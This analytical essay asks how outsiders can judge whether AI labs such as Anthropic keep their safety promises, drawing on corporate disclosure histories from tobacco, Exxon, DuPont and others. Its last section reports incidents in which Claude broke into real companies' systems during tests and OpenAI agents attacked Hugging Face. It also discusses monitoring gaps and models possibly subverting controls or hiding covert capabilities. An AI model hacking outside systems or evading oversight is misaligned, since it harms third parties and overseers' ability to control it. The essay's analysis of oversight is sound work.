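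One can think that Anthropic was right to drop the pause but wrong to have promised it. In a companion post, Mowshowitz argues that even if breaking a promise is the right decision, a company must answer for breaking it and for making a promise it was inevitably going to break. Even if Anthropic changed its mind sincerely, its next unilateral promise may not last either, so outsiders trying to predict its behaviour have reason to give that promise less weight.

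Seven months after the rewrite, Amodei (2026) called for an industry-wide slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic is willing to slow down only when its rivals do too. But a company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down first could also take both positions. Whether Anthropic slows down once its rivals have agreed to do so would help distinguish these explanations.

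### Calvin's charges and Amodei's answer

On October 19, 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic's response to the controversy over its leaked draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had defended the draft as a translation of the company's published proposals. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino as saying that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz also lists the nine charges in Calvin's broader complaint.

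Four of them concern speed. Anthropic had formed a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, and used large amounts of that power internally to accelerate AI research, and Claude now led 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Two concern its rules. Anthropic had dropped the unilateral pause and written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding limits on internal use of its models. The other three are the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress, later withdrawn, that attributed Claude's hacking of outside systems mainly to a misconfiguration.

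Amodei replied two days later. He described the four charges about speed as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and defended the two changes to the rules as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the other three better. He then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had improved safety at a high commercial cost. The table sorts them using Quek's kinds of cost, where they fit:

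| Decision | Main kind of cost | What outsiders can check | What they can't easily check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Tied hands: penalties for breaking the law | Public support and the final text | Whether Anthropic argued privately for a stronger bill |
| Strict biological safeguards | Instalments: lost customers | Which requests Claude refuses | Lost sales |
| Delaying Mythos | Sunk: sales lost during the delay | Release dates | How long the launch would have taken anyway |
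| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Very little, apart from political friction | The text | Whether private lobbying matches it |
| Clashing with the Department of War | Sunk and instalments: lost government business | The government's public response | What Anthropic expected to lose |
| Supporting export controls | Political friction | Public statements | How much Anthropic gains when rivals get fewer chips |
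| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Instalments: lost sales | The published policy | The size of the lost sales |
| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | Instalments: staff time and information useful to rivals | The documents | What Anthropic left out |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Sunk, once Anthropic hands over the shares | Company filings | How much good the fund will do |

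Some of these entries are much stronger evidence of sincerity than others. Support for export controls is weak evidence, because a cynical American lab would also like its Chinese competitors to have fewer chips. The essay is weak evidence too, because a cynical lab could have published it almost as easily as a sincere one. Transparency reports are better evidence, though they also reassure business customers.

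*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the gift of stock would be worth about $75 billion if it means 5% of the whole company. But giving money to the public doesn't make a model safer, so the gift is better evidence of generosity than of willingness to delay a dangerous product.

Anthropic's biological safeguards are some of the strongest evidence that it keeps its safety promises. Constantin reports Amodei's claim that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Customers can confirm the strictness. A lab that just wanted to look safe could have blocked only the obviously alarming requests and kept more biologists as customers. Fear of liability might still explain some of the extra caution.

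The clash with the Department of War is also strong evidence, but only about two specific commitments. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by ordering agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic kept both limits under this heavy pressure, in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. It seems willing to sacrifice much more for some commitments than for others.

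Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Neither list is really a record of promises kept or broken. Most of Calvin's charges describe conduct he considers dangerous, and only the changed pause commitment is clearly about an earlier promise. Most of Amodei's nine examples are sacrifices that Anthropic had never promised to make. Both men chose their examples knowing how they had turned out. Counting examples can't test Amodei's claim that his list far outweighs Calvin's, because there is no common unit for comparing a strict biology filter with a $500 billion computing deal.

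Calvin's charge about the compliance framework points to a drawback of regulation. SB 53 makes published frameworks harder to abandon, which also gives a company a reason to put as little as possible in the document it must obey and keep its more ambitious promises in one it can revise. A sincere lab's lawyers might recommend the same arrangement, so it is weak evidence of motive. But outsiders should check which document contains a promise before relying on it.

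### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

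More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, whose newsletter the same nonprofit publishes. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. This mix makes the group hard to dismiss as one faction, but the signatures aren't 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, because the signatories were mostly reacting to the same few public facts. Some presumably cared more about Anthropic's political power than about its promise to pause.

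The charge of weakened pledges is accurate, since Anthropic did remove the unilateral commitment. "Quietly" is less fair, at least for the February change, because Anthropic published the new policy and gave its reasons. The charge about self-improving AI is that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its words. Anthropic can answer that its strategy has always been to stay at the frontier so that its example influences everyone else. CA23 criticizes that strategy but says Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. However, a company with this strategy can justify almost any acceleration as necessary for safety, so its speed is weak evidence about whether it is sincere.

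The statement also doesn't establish that Anthropic is less safe than other labs. Its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, and that Anthropic is the target because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That is a good reason to hold Anthropic to its word, but a lab that had promised nothing would have escaped the same criticism.

Ten days later, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the centre. This general defence was the closest thing to a reply, and it did not address the specific charges. Late that month Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers "are willing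 (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic's February rewrite gives outsiders a reason to prefer requiring developers to do this over relying on their willingness.

### Which promises to count

The companies' ranking in the White House scores can change with which promises are counted and how they are weighted, even when each method is defensible. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Anthropic met 24. Three of the indicators concern a commitment to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and education, which has little to do with whether a model is safe. Without those three, Anthropic leads with 24 of 27 (89%) to OpenAI's 23 (85%). If all eight commitments are instead given equal weight, regardless of how many indicators each has, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 85% to 77%, and Microsoft moves above Google.

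Military use is another example. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Observers who count Anthropic's original ban will conclude that it abandoned a principle as soon as the military became an attractive customer, while those who count only the two limits it defended in 2026 will conclude that it keeps its principles at great expense.

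Some critics would judge labs by different promises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots do now. In her view, even a fully kept promise to pause would not have addressed that present harm. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of violating its founding promise and includes previously unreported details of what its leaders had promised. Assurances that were never published may matter a great deal to the people who relied on them, but outsiders can rarely establish the exact wording.

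A fair record would start with every dated, written promise, including any a company has deleted from its website. Anthropic makes this easier with a page that matches its commitments to its actions, which Wang and colleagues praise as a model for other companies. But the company decides what counts as keeping a promise on such a page, so the observer should set their own standard in advance, as with release dates.

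The observer should also record how much each promise would have cost to keep when it fell due. Suppose a lab kept 18 of 20 promises, and the two it broke were the only ones that would have cost it more than $100 million. Those two broken promises are a much better guide to what the lab will do when safety requires a large sacrifice than its overall rate of 90%, although two cases are too few for much confidence.

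## What do disclosure histories in other industries show?

AI labs have been making safety promises for only a few years, so few of the promises that are expensive to keep have come due. Older industries have made comparable promises for decades, and outsiders can now check some of them against measured pollution or companies' internal files. Checks that cover a whole industry are especially useful because they include companies nobody has accused of wrongdoing.

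### Chemical plants and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry lost much of the public's trust in the 1980s, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company could meet the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less office paper. Members graded themselves, and during the programme's first decade the association expelled no member for falling short.

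King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the Responsible Care program behaved better than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release reports required by US law. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production. They classed a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than predicted.

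Firms that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to join Responsible Care. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, partly because few firms changed their membership. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

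The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest, as one possible explanation, that the programme turned critics' attention towards the companies outside it. Membership would then have protected companies from scrutiny, which would have been most valuable to those with the most to hide. An outsider in 1990 who took membership as a sign of care would have been slightly worse at judging companies than one who ignored it.

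Members may also have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't show, such as by reporting their emissions more carefully. Economists later tried to correct for this by estimating what members would have done outside the programme. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But a companion analysis of 2,963 plants found that membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. With a different method, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants.

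So the same programme seems to have made pollution worse and accidents rarer. A likely reason is that an accident can wreck the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, members followed the parts of the programme that benefited them. Judging these companies as simply sincere or insincere about safety would obscure this difference, and the same could be true of a lab that guards its model weights well but neglects harms to outsiders.

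The industry changed the programme. In 2002 Terry Yosie responded to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and a new security programme included third-party verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, for the Tuck School of Business, that according to a federal government report, his research had directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

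The evidence since then is less encouraging. The programme made independent certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The certifiers checked management systems rather than setting limits on emissions, which may explain these results.

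### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

Outsiders could learn little about chemical companies from their membership, but they could learn more about electric utilities from the order in which they joined. In 1994 the US Department of Energy and the utilities' trade associations agreed on the Climate Challenge, in which each participating utility would set its own goal for greenhouse gases by 2000. The industry wanted to show that voluntary action made regulation unnecessary, and the department openly said that it might do so. Utilities faced no penalty for missing their goals and could leave at any time.

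Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities. They counted a utility as an early joiner if it signed at the official ceremony in March 1995, which Vice President Al Gore attended, and as a late joiner if it signed afterwards. Utilities that join a programme may differ from those that don't, so the researchers first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or never. They then used those probabilities to explain its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000:

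| Group | Number of utilities | Estimated difference from non-participants (tons per megawatt-hour) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiners | 62 | −0.486 | Yes |
| Late joiners | 21 | +0.194 | No |
| All participants | 83 | −0.055 | No |

The size of the first effect is hard to believe. For a utility that emitted 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 and joined early, the paper calculates emissions of 0.204 tons in 2000, a fall of 70%. The paper calls this a decrease of 14.1%, which fits its own figures only as a yearly average over five years. Utilities that got more than three quarters of their electricity from fossil fuels could hardly have changed that fast. The difference between early and late joiners is more credible than the size of the estimate.

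Early joiners may have had motives other than virtue. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, to spend more on dealing with regulators and to be among the biggest sellers in their states. They had also invested more in controlling air pollution before the programme began, so they had less left to do and more to gain from getting credit for their efforts. Late joiners had invested less than even the utilities that never joined. By late 1996, signing up had become an easy way to avoid criticism. The department was announcing large pledged reductions, and a campaign group had put a utility on a list of the worst polluters partly for staying out.

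The companies that signed the White House's AI commitments first also scored better than those that signed two months later. The utilities' history suggests that the difference could reflect greater scrutiny and a head start as much as stronger commitment. But an outsider who only wants to predict companies' conduct can still use the order of joining, since scrutiny and a head start also affect conduct.

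Other research on the utilities is broadly consistent with these results. An earlier evaluation by Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider, cited by Delmas and Montes-Sancho, found that participants had not cut emissions significantly more than others in the first two years. In *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) studied a registry in which utilities could report their greenhouse gas reductions to the same department. As a group, the utilities that took part reported reductions while their total emissions rose. They could do this by reporting only individual projects that had gone well.

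### What supporters of climate disclosure left out

Selective reporting is also the main charge against companies that backed the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In 2017 the task force, set up by the world's financial regulators, recommended that companies tell investors about their climate risks under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Disclosures on governance and risk management mostly concern committees and procedures. Investors learn how exposed a company is and what it plans to do from its disclosures on strategy, metrics and targets.

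For *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to sort sentences in annual reports under these headings. In a summary for an investors' association, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold write that they applied it to more than 800 companies that supported the recommendations. Disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, mostly on governance and risk management. The task force's own assessment found an increase of 6 points, but it used a yes-or-no measure and included non-supporters. French companies disclosed much more, including about strategy and targets, after France made climate reporting mandatory for large financial institutions.

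This study followed only supporters, so it couldn't show what they would have disclosed without the recommendations. A later analysis compared US supporters with non-supporters over twelve years and found more favorable results. After 2017, supporters disclosed significantly more about governance, strategy and risk management, but not significantly more about metrics. Both analyses therefore found the same gap, and metrics are what an outsider would most need to check whether a company had kept its commitments.

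In a follow-up, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) measured vagueness instead of quantity. Their cheap talk index is the share of a company's climate commitments that are not specific, so a company with ten commitments, six of them vague, scores 0.6. Across 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, according to a presentation of the results, TCFD supporters scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than comparable companies. Companies with independently verified emissions targets scored about the same as others. Only companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to change, scored lower, by 0.04 to 0.06.

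If these associations are causal, persistent questioning by investors made companies' disclosures more specific, while a public endorsement of disclosure did not. But Climate Action 100+ chose which companies to target, and those companies may also have been under pressure from others.

Vague commitments were an unreliable guide to emissions. Companies with higher scores increased their total emissions more between 2017 and 2020, but there was no clear relationship over the whole period from 2010. The amount of disclosure is a poor guide too. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of this research, cites several studies in which companies with higher emissions disclosed more about the climate. These companies may be trying to improve their image, or answering the questions that investors ask heavy polluters.

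Comparing what companies say with what they do is also hard. Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026), in *Measuring climate credibility?*, divided each company's growth in emissions by how often its executives had used climate language on the previous year's calls with investors. They warn that this ratio does not measure intent. A company can cut its emissions by selling a factory, and a climate phrase may be part of a promise, a warning or a description of the weather. To treat climate talk as a costly signal, researchers would need to know what the company had committed to, how the cost differed between sincere and insincere companies, and what stopped insincere companies from sending the same signal.

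Their own results show how easily such comparisons mislead. Across 2,707 companies, those with a higher ratio seemed to rely less on bank loans, as they might if they wanted to avoid a bank's scrutiny. But when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, the estimate shrank by about four fifths and was no longer statistically significant. The pattern had come mostly from lasting differences between companies. A ranking of AI labs by how their conduct compares with their talk could have the same error, which would be harder to detect with far fewer companies.

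### The tobacco companies' Frank Statement

Statistics can show that companies' conduct differed from their promises, but they rarely show what managers believed, which internal files sometimes do. On January 4, 1954, most of the large American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. A month earlier, researchers had reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice caused tumours. The companies replied that they believed their products were not harmful. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research through a new committee, led by a respected scientist and advised by people from outside the industry.

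Lawsuits and leaks in the 1990s made millions of pages of the companies' documents public. In 1953, the year before the statement, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British tobacco industry scientists visiting the United States reported that all but one of the people they had met there, many of them in the industry, believed that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. A 1969 memo from the same company contained the line "doubt is our product." A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

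These documents are much stronger evidence about the companies' later conduct than about their conduct in January 1954. The later conduct is also harder to excuse, because the evidence against cigarettes had grown. One chemist's review doesn't prove that every executive who approved the 1954 statement thought it false, and some may have hoped that research would clear cigarettes.

Research spending would have misled an outsider trying to judge the companies' sincerity. The committee and its successor gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades, and some of the science was good, but much of it concerned how cancer develops in general rather than whether cigarettes cause it. A cynical company could earn the money back many times over, because it could use every new study to argue that the question was still open. The companies also never said in the statement what finding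 would persuade them to change or withdraw their product.

Release order would have misled the outsider here too, because the apparent safeguard arrived early. Kent cigarettes went on sale in 1952 with a new filter, which advertisements presented as a great advance in protecting health. Filtered brands grew from about 1% of American sales in 1950 to about half in 1960. The filters did little to protect smokers, who often drew harder or smoked more to get the same nicotine, and Kent's first filter contained asbestos. Judged only by when it introduced filters, the industry's record would have looked excellent. Only independent testing against a minimum performance standard would have shown the outsider how little the filters protected smokers.

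Observers could have judged the tobacco industry's sincerity correctly from its lobbying and product labels about thirty years before the documents came out. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Any company that put health above every other consideration could have printed a warning on its packets the next day, at almost no expense except lost sales. Instead, the industry resisted the government's plan for strong warnings on packets and in advertisements. The law that Congress passed in 1965 required only a mild warning on packets and temporarily barred regulators from requiring one in advertisements. Warning labels are a good counterpart for telling sincere companies from insincere ones because they were feasible, under the companies' control and unprofitable.

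### Exxon's projections

Exxon's case concerns what a company claimed to know rather than what it promised to do. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on how they were compared. On average they predicted warming of 0.2°C per decade, and they were at least as good as those of academic and government scientists. Exxon's scientists also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to first become detectable around 2000.

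The company's public message was different. In 2000, ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science", and its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that about 80% of the relevant internal documents accepted that climate change was real and human-caused, while about 80% of the company's newspaper advertisements on the subject expressed doubt.

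ExxonMobil replied to the 2023 study that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong, and that critics have presented honest internal debates as a disinformation campaign. It also cited a 2019 New York judgment that cleared it of misleading investors. That case concerned how the company had accounted for the future cost of climate rules, so it didn't settle whether the advertisements were honest. ExxonMobil had a better objection to the 2017 study: many of the advertisements came from Mobil, a separate company until the two merged in 1999. Supran and Oreskes responded with a further analysis, finding misleading statements by Exxon, Mobil and the merged company.

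An accurate forecast also doesn't show that executives were confident in it. Exxon's scientists wrote about large uncertainties, as other climate scientists did at the time. But uncertainty about the amount of warming doesn't justify telling the public that nobody could make reasonable predictions, when the company's own staff had been making them for two decades.

Exxon's spending on climate research and alternative energy around 1980 was a poor guide to how its later management would behave when governments proposed to limit fossil fuels. The company had fitted an oil tanker, at considerable expense, with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and sea. It also owned a solar power business, and one of its chemists had built an early rechargeable lithium battery. An outsider who judged Exxon by its spending and products would have thought well of it, and the projects may have been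 sincere. But Exxon ended most of them in the 1980s, when oil had become cheaper and its budgets tighter, although the case for concern about the climate had not weakened.

The most reliable sign of insincerity was the contrast between Exxon's advertisements and its scientists' articles in academic journals, which anyone in the 1990s could have compared. The company's lobbying was weaker evidence. Exxon belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, a business group that fought binding limits on emissions, but a company could honestly believe that such limits were bad policy. It is harder for that belief to explain why a company would oppose the limits with scientific claims that its own researchers' published work contradicted.

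### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory, but it told Congress in 1974 and newspaper readers in 1975 that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Like AI companies' conditional promises, this one left the company to judge whether the condition had been met.

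DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s but wound down most of this work around 1980, even though the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, its highest estimate up to then. But the threat of further regulation had faded, and without regulation few customers would pay more for a substitute. By 1984 the academy had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%, which gave DuPont a better excuse for not pursuing substitutes than it had when it cut the research.

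British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont supported international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Three US senators then asked DuPont to honour its old pledge. On March 4, 1988, its chief executive, Richard Heckert, refused, saying the evidence didn't show a need for dramatic reductions. On March 15 an international panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone had already declined over populated northern regions. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

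The speed of that decision suggests that the pledge, or at least the evidence it referred to, had some influence. A company that had never meant to act could have cited the treaty, which required only a 50% cut, as a reason to do no more. But DuPont gave up little. CFCs brought in about 2% of its revenue, the original patents had expired, and the treaty was about to shrink the market anyway. Customers would still need refrigeration, and few companies could develop and produce the more expensive replacements.

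Some scholars argue that DuPont supported regulation because it expected to profit from substitutes. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson doubts that DuPont was ahead of its rivals when it changed its position, since it had neglected research on substitutes for years. Both views could be partly right, because DuPont may have had no secret invention in 1986 and still have expected to do well in a market where every company had to start again.

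The public benefited even if DuPont acted only for profit. Its change of position made it easier for governments to tighten the treaty and harder for other producers to claim that a phase-out was impossible. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. But many of the replacement chemicals proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

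Outsiders who judged DuPont only by its 1988 announcement would have trusted it too much. Its interest in substitutes was also a poor guide on its own, because it would have led them to dismiss the company's support for the treaty as a sales strategy and perhaps miss a chance to work with it. The timing of DuPont's decision to drop its research was the most informative sign. Both DuPont and Exxon abandoned work on alternatives after business conditions changed, without any discovery that the danger had passed. If an AI lab closes a safety project, outsiders should ask whether the risk has fallen or only the pressure to deal with it.

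### Why famous cases mislead

People can read the tobacco companies' private memos because smokers died and states sued. Few lawyers demand the files of a company whose product turned out to be harmless. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 companies make safety promises and 700 of them are sincere. If the files of one in 20 sincere companies and half the insincere ones become public, historians will have 35 sincere companies and 150 insincere ones to study. About 81% of the companies they study will be insincere, although only 30% of all the companies were.

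The same bias can make an innocent habit look like a warning sign. Tobacco companies and Exxon both paid for impressive research, but an observer who wanted to treat a lab's large research budget as a sign that it is hiding something would also need to know how many honest companies paid for research. Studying scandals can't provide that number. DuPont's story is unusual too, because it is famous for ending in one of the most successful environmental treaties. Histories of scandals and of famous successes both leave out companies that kept ordinary promises without attracting attention.

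The studies of chemical plants and utilities largely avoid this problem, because their samples included companies whether or not anything had gone wrong. The studies relied on standard measurements that companies had to report by law. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is still one of those industries, because no public register records harmful incidents and safeguards in the same way for every lab.

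A more basic difference is that tobacco companies wanted customers to believe their product was safe, while AI labs warn that theirs could be catastrophic. In the damning tobacco documents, staff privately accepted a danger that the company denied. The equivalent for an AI lab might be messages in which executives privately dismissed the lab's warnings, or accepted them and launched anyway. The tobacco pattern fits better for harms that labs have less reason to publicize, such as teenagers coming to depend on a chatbot. A lab that speaks frankly about extinction may therefore not be equally frank about everything else.

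## What can outside inspection establish that release order cannot?

Lawsuits and leaks exposed files showing what tobacco executives privately believed, but only decades after the promises were made. An inspector inside an AI lab can examine similar evidence while the lab still has time to change course. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators in, but on quite different terms.

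### What an inspector can see

Some models have no release date to study. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models as of July 15, and the most capable was "Model 2", which only Anthropic used. An inspector can ask who uses such a model and what monitors it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before launch can't show whether monitoring covers every internal use or how staff respond to an alarm. Labs can provide the access inspectors need. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

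Inspection can also correct a lab's honest mistakes about its own safeguards. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling records for METR found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR didn't discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic might not have either if it hadn't had to hand over its records. Hochberg's *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reports that OpenAI recognised the agents that attacked Hugging Face as its own only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. In October, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI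 then extended that monitoring.

An inspector can compare a lab's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a confidential version of the same report gave a central estimate only slightly under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR used one of the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it expressed more confidence than the company had.

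The reasons for a delay are harder to inspect. To find out why Anthropic held Mythos back for nine weeks, an inspector would want the launch schedule from before the decision, a record of the available chips and the messages in which staff argued about the delay. If Anthropic had always planned to launch in June, it gave up little by waiting. Documents written before the inspector arrived are the most useful, because staff who expect an outsider to read their minutes may write them differently.

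Nobody has announced an inspection of this kind. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they can show whether its precautions work but not why it chose its release dates. Amodei's September pledge came closer, because under it embedded evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments.

### When a good record reflects an easy test

METR's October 20 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody had intended. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and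 weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A lab with limited models can have a clean record without being careful. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year at a careful lab and a 0.2% chance at a careless one. A year without a catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of 0.999 / 0.998, or about 1.001, so an observer who started at even odds has learned almost nothing about whether the lab is careful. If a stronger model raises the chances to 5% and 40%, the ratio for a clean year is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, and the probability that the lab is careful rises from 50% to 61%.

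The first claim in Anthropic's safety argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That claim becomes harder to defend as models become more capable, so the argument then depends more on the safeguards. Anthropic lists as one of the argument's limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

More access would help with this problem but wouldn't solve it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is meant to address the second difficulty by building inspections around specific claims from the developer. One claim Apollo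 is to assess at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. A single clear counterexample would refute that claim, but failing to find one would prove much less.

### What the terms reveal

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's employee-like access on October 15. The arrangement covers six METR staff, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The terms of three of these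 arrangements differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Within an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the lab can withhold | Narrow redactions, but no veto | Confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
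| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Giving up a veto comes close to meeting Spence's condition for a useful signal, because a lab risks little if the inspectors are likely to approve of what they find and a lot if they are likely to be appalled. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions. Anthropic did have a veto over the critical review of October 20, which METR had agreed to write under older terms, but it neither used the veto nor redacted anything. The review is unusually good evidence about Anthropic because Anthropic could have blocked it. Without a veto, METR's reports become more reliable guides to the danger, but their publication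 is weaker evidence of Anthropic's willingness to accept criticism.

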